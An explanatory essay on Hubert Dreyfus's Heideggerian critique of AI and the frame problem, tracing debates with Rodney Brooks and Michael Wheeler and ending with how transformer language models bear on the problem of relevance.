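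The dates do not support this. "Intelligence without Representation", the paper Dreyfus quotes, came out in 1991, but Brooks had already set out the subsumption architecture in a September 1985 laboratory memo, *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot*, six months before Dreyfus's talk. The journal version appeared in 1986, in the same month as the talk.

However, Brooks had not yet given up world models. In the memo he called map making "of crucial importance" and said that the robot must model the world as three-dimensional. Seven months earlier, *A Mobile Robot Project* (Brooks, 1985) had set out plans for the robot to build maps and keep explicit models of everything it was uncertain about. The slogan that sounds most like Dreyfus therefore came after the architecture. The talk could have influenced the slogan, but there is no good evidence that it did.

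Brooks denied any debt to Heidegger. In "Intelligence without Representation" he acknowledged that his approach resembled work inspired by Heidegger, such as Agre and Chapman's, but said his own was "based purely on engineering considerations". He did credit Herbert Simon, whose work Dreyfus had gone to RAND to criticize, with a principle in the 1985 memo that complex behaviour may simply reflect a complex environment. He also appealed to evolution. Because insects appeared about 450 million years ago and writing less than 5,000 years ago, he inferred that perceiving and moving were the hard part of intelligence and that reasoning was fairly simple once they were in place.

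Some of Heidegger's ideas may have reached Brooks indirectly, through Agre and Chapman. Brooks listed the realisations behind the new robotics, which he dated to around 1984. The first was that most of what people do is routine activity, not planning, and he cited Agre and Chapman for it. But he presented their work as one of several parallel lines of research and did not say that his robots came from it.

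In *Flesh and Machines* (2002), Brooks credited Dreyfus with being right about many issues, including that the way people operate in the world is "intimately coupled to the existence of their body". This does not show that Brooks learned it from him.

The two slogans also mean different things. Brooks meant that a robot should check its sensors often instead of relying on a stored description that might be out of date. Dreyfus meant that people live among things that already have significance for them. Herbert's laser could measure the shape of a can on a desk, but the can had no significance for Herbert in Dreyfus's sense.

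### Did Brooks give up representation?

Müller (2007), in *Is there a Future for AI without Representation?*, argues that Brooks's robots have as much or as little representation as traditional AI systems, and that Brooks's real target was central control. Müller's best example is Toto, a later robot from the same laboratory. Toto recognised landmarks such as walls and corridors, assigned a small group of processes to each new one, and linked the groups for neighbouring places. When someone pressed a button to choose a destination, activity spread back from it through these links and guided the robot there. Brooks said that Toto had a map and a sense of where it was on the map. Toto had no central program that read the map and issued orders.

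Müller also quotes Brooks as allowing "representations which are partial models of the world". Herbert fits the slogan better than Toto, because Herbert could collect a can without any stored description of the office. But Müller is right that the slogan exaggerates what the robots had in common. Agre likewise tried to reform the idea of representation, not abolish it. So neither man went as far as Dreyfus, who held that skilled action needs no representations.

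### Fixed features and the humanoid robot Cog

Dreyfus called Brooks's approach an important advance, but he made the same objection to it as to Pengi. The robots respond to fixed features of their surroundings and cannot detect when a change of context alters how those features matter. Herbert would presumably have taken a soda can that someone was using as a pencil holder, because its laser detected only the shape. A person would see that the can was in use and when it had become rubbish again.

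Brooks claimed in 2002 that one of his simulated robots could handle the frame problem because it never referred to an internal description that might go out of date. That deals with the narrow version of the problem but not the broad one, since the designer has still decided which features the sensors detect and what response each one triggers. When people complained more generally that his robots could not do one thing or another, Brooks reasonably replied that nobody dismisses an elephant's intelligence as unworthy of study just because it cannot play chess, and that his group should be free to work step by step, as the builders of symbolic AI had done.

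In the 1990s Brooks's group began a much more ambitious project, a humanoid robot called Cog. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, who worked on the project, announced in 1994 that Cog would be able to speak and to use its eyes to guide how it handled objects. By 2007 Cog was in a museum, and Dreyfus wrote that it had failed to achieve any of its goals. Dennett told him that the project had made progress on all of them, only more slowly than expected, and blamed a shortage of graduate students. Dreyfus replied that if the project had really been making progress, students would have stayed or been replaced.

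That reply is weak, because students also leave when they graduate or the money runs out. Dreyfus had a better argument about what counts as progress. Dennett seemed to assume that human intelligence is further along the same line as insect intelligence, so that any improvement on an insect-like robot is a step towards it. Dreyfus's brother Stuart had compared this reasoning to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards flying to the moon. Brooks was less confident than Dennett. He wrote in 1997 that something essential to living systems might be "completely missing from our artificial systems", and that perhaps researchers "simply do not get it". Dreyfus agreed, and thought that Walter Freeman's model of the brain might supply what was missing.

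Brooks returned to the role of the body in a September 2025 essay, "Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity". Several companies were hoping to teach humanoid robots manual skills by training neural networks on videos of people at work. Brooks objected that human dexterity depends on a rich sense of touch, which videos do not record. He argued that researchers had decades of experience in capturing images and speech in a form that a network could learn from, but nothing comparable for touch.

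## How did Michael Wheeler build on Dreyfus, and why did they disagree?

Michael Wheeler, a philosopher at the University of Stirling, thought that robots like Brooks's already contained part of a solution to the frame problem. *Reconstructing the Cognitive World* (Wheeler, 2005) proposes Heidegger's philosophy as a foundation for cognitive science. Dreyfus attacked the book in the same 2007 essay in which he criticised Agre and Brooks, and Wheeler restated the argument and replied in *Cognition in Context* (Wheeler, 2008). Wheeler sets out Dreyfus's diagnosis of the frame problem at length and accepts most of it, but the two disagreed about how to solve the problem.

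### Thrownness without a mechanism

Wheeler wanted an account of relevance that would work for "non-magical systems", his term for machines, including people. He traced the regress Dreyfus described to the assumption that thinking starts from context-free elements. If it does, something else must always determine when each element is relevant.

Heidegger thought that people first hear a motorcycle or a creaking wagon, and that it takes "a very artificial and complicated frame of mind" to hear a pure noise. He used the term "thrownness" for the way a person always finds herself already in a context where things matter to her. On Dreyfus's account, people escape the regress because they never have to add meaning to meaningless facts.

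Wheeler also defended the diagnosis against a reply based on Herbert Simon's work. Simon argued that people have limited time and memory, so they ignore a great deal and settle for a good enough choice. According to the reply, the frame problem might therefore arise only for an ideally rational machine. Wheeler answered that if a person has to judge when to use a mental shortcut, she faces the problem of relevance again. If she uses the shortcut regardless of context, nothing ensures that the facts she ignores are irrelevant.

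But Wheeler called Dreyfus's solution "radically incomplete", because saying that people are thrown does not explain how a brain and body could make them so. He borrowed an argument from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn that a crisis in a scientific theory does not justify abandoning it until a plausible rival is available. Wheeler concluded that cognitive scientists had no good reason to give up representations until someone described a machine that was thrown.

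This complaint is fairer against thrownness, which Dreyfus offered as an explanation, than against his criticism of symbolic AI. He could be right about the faults of symbolic AI without knowing how to repair them.

### The cricket and the obstacle course

Wheeler's first example of a suitable mechanism came from Barbara Webb, who built a robot in the 1990s to model how a female cricket finds a mate. The male sings with a rhythm peculiar to his species. The female's eardrum vibrates more strongly on the side nearer the sound, so she can reach him by repeatedly turning towards that side. A nerve cell connects each ear to the system that moves her legs, and its activity fades at a rate matched to the rhythm of the song, so a sound with the wrong rhythm does not make her turn. She therefore does not need to process sounds in general and then work out which of them is a male.

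Wheeler argued that such a mechanism never has to identify its context, because it works only in the context for which it evolved. He took this to be what thrownness looks like at the level of causes. One objection is that crickets are born with the mechanism, while people learn most of theirs. Wheeler replied that a learned routine could work in the same way.

A loudspeaker playing the right song would presumably attract the cricket too. Evolution has made the song a good enough sign of a mate, but the cricket cannot notice when the song no longer indicates one. Dreyfus had found the same limitation in Brooks's robots.

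Webb's robot had no representations, but Wheeler thought Dreyfus was wrong to reject them altogether. Nicolas Franceschini and two colleagues had built a robot that headed for a light while avoiding obstacles. Its main visual system, modelled partly on a fly's eye, detected only motion, so the robot was blind when it stood still. While it moved, it used the apparent motion of objects to make a temporary map of the directions of obstacles. A second visual system detected the direction of the light. The robot combined this direction with the map and chose the heading closest to the light that avoided every obstacle it had detected. It made new maps after each movement, and never calculated an obstacle's shape or position in the room.

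Wheeler called these maps action-oriented representations, adapting a term from the philosopher Andy Clark. A chair appears in the map only as a region to avoid on the way to the light, with its direction given relative to the robot. Agre had compared his deictic representations with the ready-to-hand. Wheeler thought instead that people deal with the ready-to-hand without experiencing any representations, and that action-oriented representations belong to the unready-to-hand. A driver with a puncture, for example, thinks of her tyre as the thing stopping her journey.

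### Moving between contexts

The robot had only one task, so it never had to decide whether finding the light still mattered. Wheeler therefore divided the frame problem in two. The intra-context problem is how a machine acts flexibly within a context. The inter-context problem is how it adapts to new contexts when nobody can say in advance how many there will be.

*Framing the predictive mind* (Reynolds, 2024) gives an everyday example of moving between contexts. A man is hammering at his fence when he hears the washing machine finish and realises he needs to hang out the clothes while they can still dry. His skill with a hammer does not explain why that sound interrupts him when so many others do not. A special mechanism for laundry would deal with this case, but Wheeler accepted that no collection of such mechanisms could cover an open-ended range of cases.

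For this he turned to GasNets, artificial neural networks that Phil Husbands and colleagues developed in the 1990s. In an ordinary network, one unit excites or inhibits another through a connection between them. A GasNet's units can also release a simulated gas, which spreads and changes how every nearby unit responds to its inputs. Those units may then release gas of their own, so a network with very few units can reorganise itself while running.

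Clark calls this kind of process continuous reciprocal causation. Each part of the system influences many others and is influenced by them, and its contribution may change radically over time. Wheeler suggested that evolution or learning could tune such a system to adapt to new contexts. He also thought the process conflicts with representation. In Franceschini's robot, one part makes a map and another uses it. But when every part's job keeps changing, it is hard to say which part is sending information to which.

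Wheeler admitted that the evidence was "far from decisive", and it was weaker than that phrase suggests. Researchers had used simulated evolution to produce GasNets that could steer a robot towards a target or tell simple things apart. These networks had reorganised themselves, but they had not switched between activities like mending a fence and doing the laundry.

### Dreyfus's rabbit

Dreyfus called Wheeler's proposal "pseudo Heideggerian AI" and accused him of a "cognitivist misreading" of Heidegger, meaning that Wheeler still treated people as minds that solve problems with representations. He saw the project as a regression to the symbolic AI that came before Brooks. He also objected to Wheeler's support for the extended mind, the idea that a notebook can be part of a person's memory. Dreyfus argued that moving beliefs from the head to a notebook keeps the assumption that people relate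 to the world mainly through beliefs.

Dreyfus agreed that people use representations when something goes wrong. But he thought that even the driver with the puncture relies on a more basic familiarity with her surroundings, which he called background coping, and that this familiarity involves no representations. For example, a teacher opens the classroom window when the room gets too warm and ignores the chalk dust in the corners. She does this because past experience has changed what stands out to her, not because she has looked up facts about windows and dust and compared their relevance.

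Wheeler had asked how a system could retrieve just those beliefs that are relevant to its present context. Dreyfus argued against action-oriented representations by replacing "beliefs" with "representations" and asking the same question about Wheeler's own machines. If a system can make many kinds of map, something has to determine which kind it needs now.

Dreyfus found his alternative in the work of Walter Freeman, a neuroscientist who spent years recording the brains of alert, moving rabbits. On Freeman's account, a hungry rabbit sniffs around until it finds food, such as a carrot. Success strengthens connections between neurons in its olfactory bulb, the part of the brain that first receives signals about smell. When the rabbit is hungry again and smells something similar, the whole bulb becomes chaotically active and then settles into a pattern, as a ball rolls to the bottom of a bowl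 wherever it starts. This pattern is called an attractor, and the rabbit has one for each class of smell it has learned.

Freeman reported that these patterns correspond to what a smell means to the rabbit, not to the smell's chemistry. When the rabbit learned a new smell, the other patterns shifted a little. Dreyfus concluded that the brain has no separate store of items to search. The smell of a carrot directly prepares the rabbit to eat it or carry it off, depending on which attractor is active, and if things go badly the brain jumps to another attractor. Because the arrangement of attractors collapses and re-forms with each sniff, the rabbit does not get stuck in one context. Dreyfus supposed that something similar happens when people shift their attention, and that familiar situations in the background can draw them in.

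Freeman's model gave Dreyfus the kind of mechanism Wheeler had asked for, but his evidence had the same weakness as Wheeler's, because a rabbit switching from eating a carrot to hiding is much simpler than a person remembering the laundry. Freeman did not claim to know in detail how strengthened connections produced an attractor, and Dreyfus wrote that time would tell whether the model was on the right track. A defender of representations could also reply that a pattern that reliably corresponds to "food" is itself a representation.

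Dreyfus also raised a much larger difficulty. Smells matter to the rabbit because of its body and needs. To find the same things relevant as people do, a machine would need a model of a human body, with human desires, pleasures, pains and cultural background. Dreyfus thought that computers containing such models "haven't a chance of being realized in the real world".

### Wheeler's concession

In his reply, Wheeler admitted that he had paid too little attention to background coping and accepted that it makes all other skilled activity possible. He also pointed out that Freeman's account of the rabbit's brain describes continuous reciprocal causation. So he and Dreyfus now agreed that the process that lets people move between contexts probably uses no representations.

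Wheeler did not accept that every representation brings back the frame problem. Franceschini's robot made maps, but it never had to search for the relevant one, because it made each map for its next movement and then replaced it. He argued that the close fit between a special-purpose mechanism and its surroundings solved the intra-context problem, whether or not the mechanism used representations. He concluded that this fit and continuous reciprocal causation are equally basic.

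Wheeler is right that Dreyfus's question about choosing between maps does not arise for the robot, which has one task and one way of making maps. The question does arise once a machine has several tasks, and there Wheeler relied on the same sort of process as Dreyfus. Their remaining disagreement was much narrower than Dreyfus implied when he spoke of a regression to symbolic AI.

Welchman (2008), in a review of *Reconstructing the Cognitive World*, raised objections that affect both Wheeler and Dreyfus. He said that Wheeler's only fully worked example of an action-oriented representation, Franceschini's robot, was "not much to go on". He also thought that linguistics is a counterexample to Wheeler's view of smooth activity. People speak their own language without thinking about grammar, yet linguists have explained this skill with considerable success by unconscious rules and representations.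 Papert had made a similar point against Dreyfus in 1968, and Wheeler's account of the ready-to-hand does not really answer it.

Another of Welchman's examples supports Dreyfus's position. Adrian Thompson used simulated evolution to design a circuit on a silicon chip whose parts were already organised to communicate with one another. The resulting circuit bypassed that organisation and relied on uncontrolled electrical properties of the material. If evolution works on brains in the same way, they may lack the distinct, communicating parts that Wheeler's representations require.

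In *Naturalizing Dasein*, Masís (2014) objects that neither Dreyfus nor Wheeler is faithful to Heidegger. Heidegger was asking what makes it possible for people to encounter a world at all, and Masís thinks no study of robots or rabbits can answer that question. He concludes that Dreyfus was not entitled to call Wheeler a pseudo-Heideggerian. This objection matters for the interpretation of Heidegger, but Freeman's account of the rabbit could be right even if Heidegger would have rejected it.

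### Relevance in language models

Wheeler and Dreyfus wrote when no machine could handle an open-ended range of contexts. Language models can now do so without bodies, at least in language and in work done on a computer.

Shakeri (2026), in *The Metaphysics We Train*, grants that transformers, the networks behind most language models, appear to have solved the mechanical problem Dreyfus identified. They do this largely through an operation called attention. When a model processes the word "it" in the sentence "The nurse moved the box because it was wet", the model calculates a list of numbers called a query for "it" and another list called a key for every word. The model multiplies the query by each key to score how relevant that word is to "it". It then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, by raising the constant e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their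 total. If "box" scored 2, "nurse" scored 0 and there were no other words, their weights would be about 0.88 and 0.12. Information from "box" would have much more effect on how the model processes "it" than information from "nurse".

The model learns how to calculate queries and keys from a vast amount of text, so nobody writes a rule for choosing the box. It makes many comparisons between queries and keys in parallel, each with its own learned standard of relevance, and therefore doesn't need a further rule for deciding which rule applies.

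Transformers also create a difficulty for the diagnosis that Wheeler took from Dreyfus, because they start from context-free elements. The numbers that first represent the word "bank" are the same in a text about rivers as in one about money. Each layer then adjusts them using the surrounding words, and the process ends after a fixed number of layers. Adding context to context-free elements need not lead to a regress, but it does when each addition depends on an explicit rule that itself needs interpreting, as in the symbolic programs Dreyfus first attacked.

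Wheeler's proposal about moving between contexts also fails as a general requirement. He listed features that he thought restricted most neural networks, including uniform units, noise-free processing and activity that moves forward through the network in an orderly way. A standard transformer has all of these when it calculates its next word. Each word it produces becomes part of its input, but its units do not keep changing one another's basic properties as a GasNet's do. A machine can evidently change contexts without continuous reciprocal causation, though brains may still depend on it.

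Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, tested relevance more directly. Each model acted as a city guide for someone going to the library. Oka gave it ten facts about the city, such as a broken-down car, mimosa in bloom and an apartment building that could collapse at any moment, and asked which ones affected the route. Oka then added that a path near the café was closed and that the visitor also wanted to take a train to a museum. Oka ran the test five times on each of 13 models or model versions and marked the answers out of 60. Several of the commercial models, all since superseded, scored consistently high, while the small open models' scores varied.

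Dreyfus could have objected that Oka had already reduced the world to ten facts, as the designers of micro-worlds did. The test shows that a model can sort a short list, which is easier than noticing something nobody has listed. Everyday use is better evidence, because people bring language models problems that no experimenter has prepared.

These results count heavily against Dreyfus's claim that a machine would need a detailed model of a human body before it could find the right things relevant. They count less against his earlier claim that a network must treat the same things as similar that people do. Language models seem to have met that condition by learning from text written by people with bodies and needs about things that mattered to them. Millerman School's *Being-in-the-World-Model* argues that language models may be closer to having a world than systems that learn physics, because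 Heidegger used "world" to mean a horizon of meaning rather than a collection of physical objects.

Other recent writers think that part of Dreyfus's argument survives. *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) extends his criticism to transformers, arguing that models sometimes invent false statements because they lack any existential grounding. But an invented court case is usually relevant to the user's request, so the failure is one of truth rather than relevance. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) comes closer to Dreyfus's point about needs. It describes values as filters that spare an agent from considering everything, and illustrates the scale of the problem with chess, where a player with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns would face some 4 × 10^88 sequences.

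Shakeri accepts the engineering success of language models but argues, as Winograd did in 2025, that they still lack care. A model may calculate that one reading of a situation is 60% likely and another 40%, but Shakeri thinks it cannot recognise that some situations call for a commitment instead of a probability. Dreyfus had made the bolder claim that a machine without human needs could not learn to act intelligently in the human world. Shakeri keeps his point about needs but drops most of his prediction.

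There is also still no agreed explanation of how people find what is relevant. Reynolds uses Dreyfus's argument against predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and corrects its errors, and finds that the theory does not yet explain how people move flexibly between contexts. *What active inference still can't do* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about active inference, a related theory on which agents also act to make their predictions come true, and adds that every other framework in cognitive science has failed too. A working language model does not refute this, because engineers can train a network to find what is relevant without knowing how a brain does so. A transformer may not be the kind of mechanism Wheeler asked for, which would explain relevance in "machines like us".
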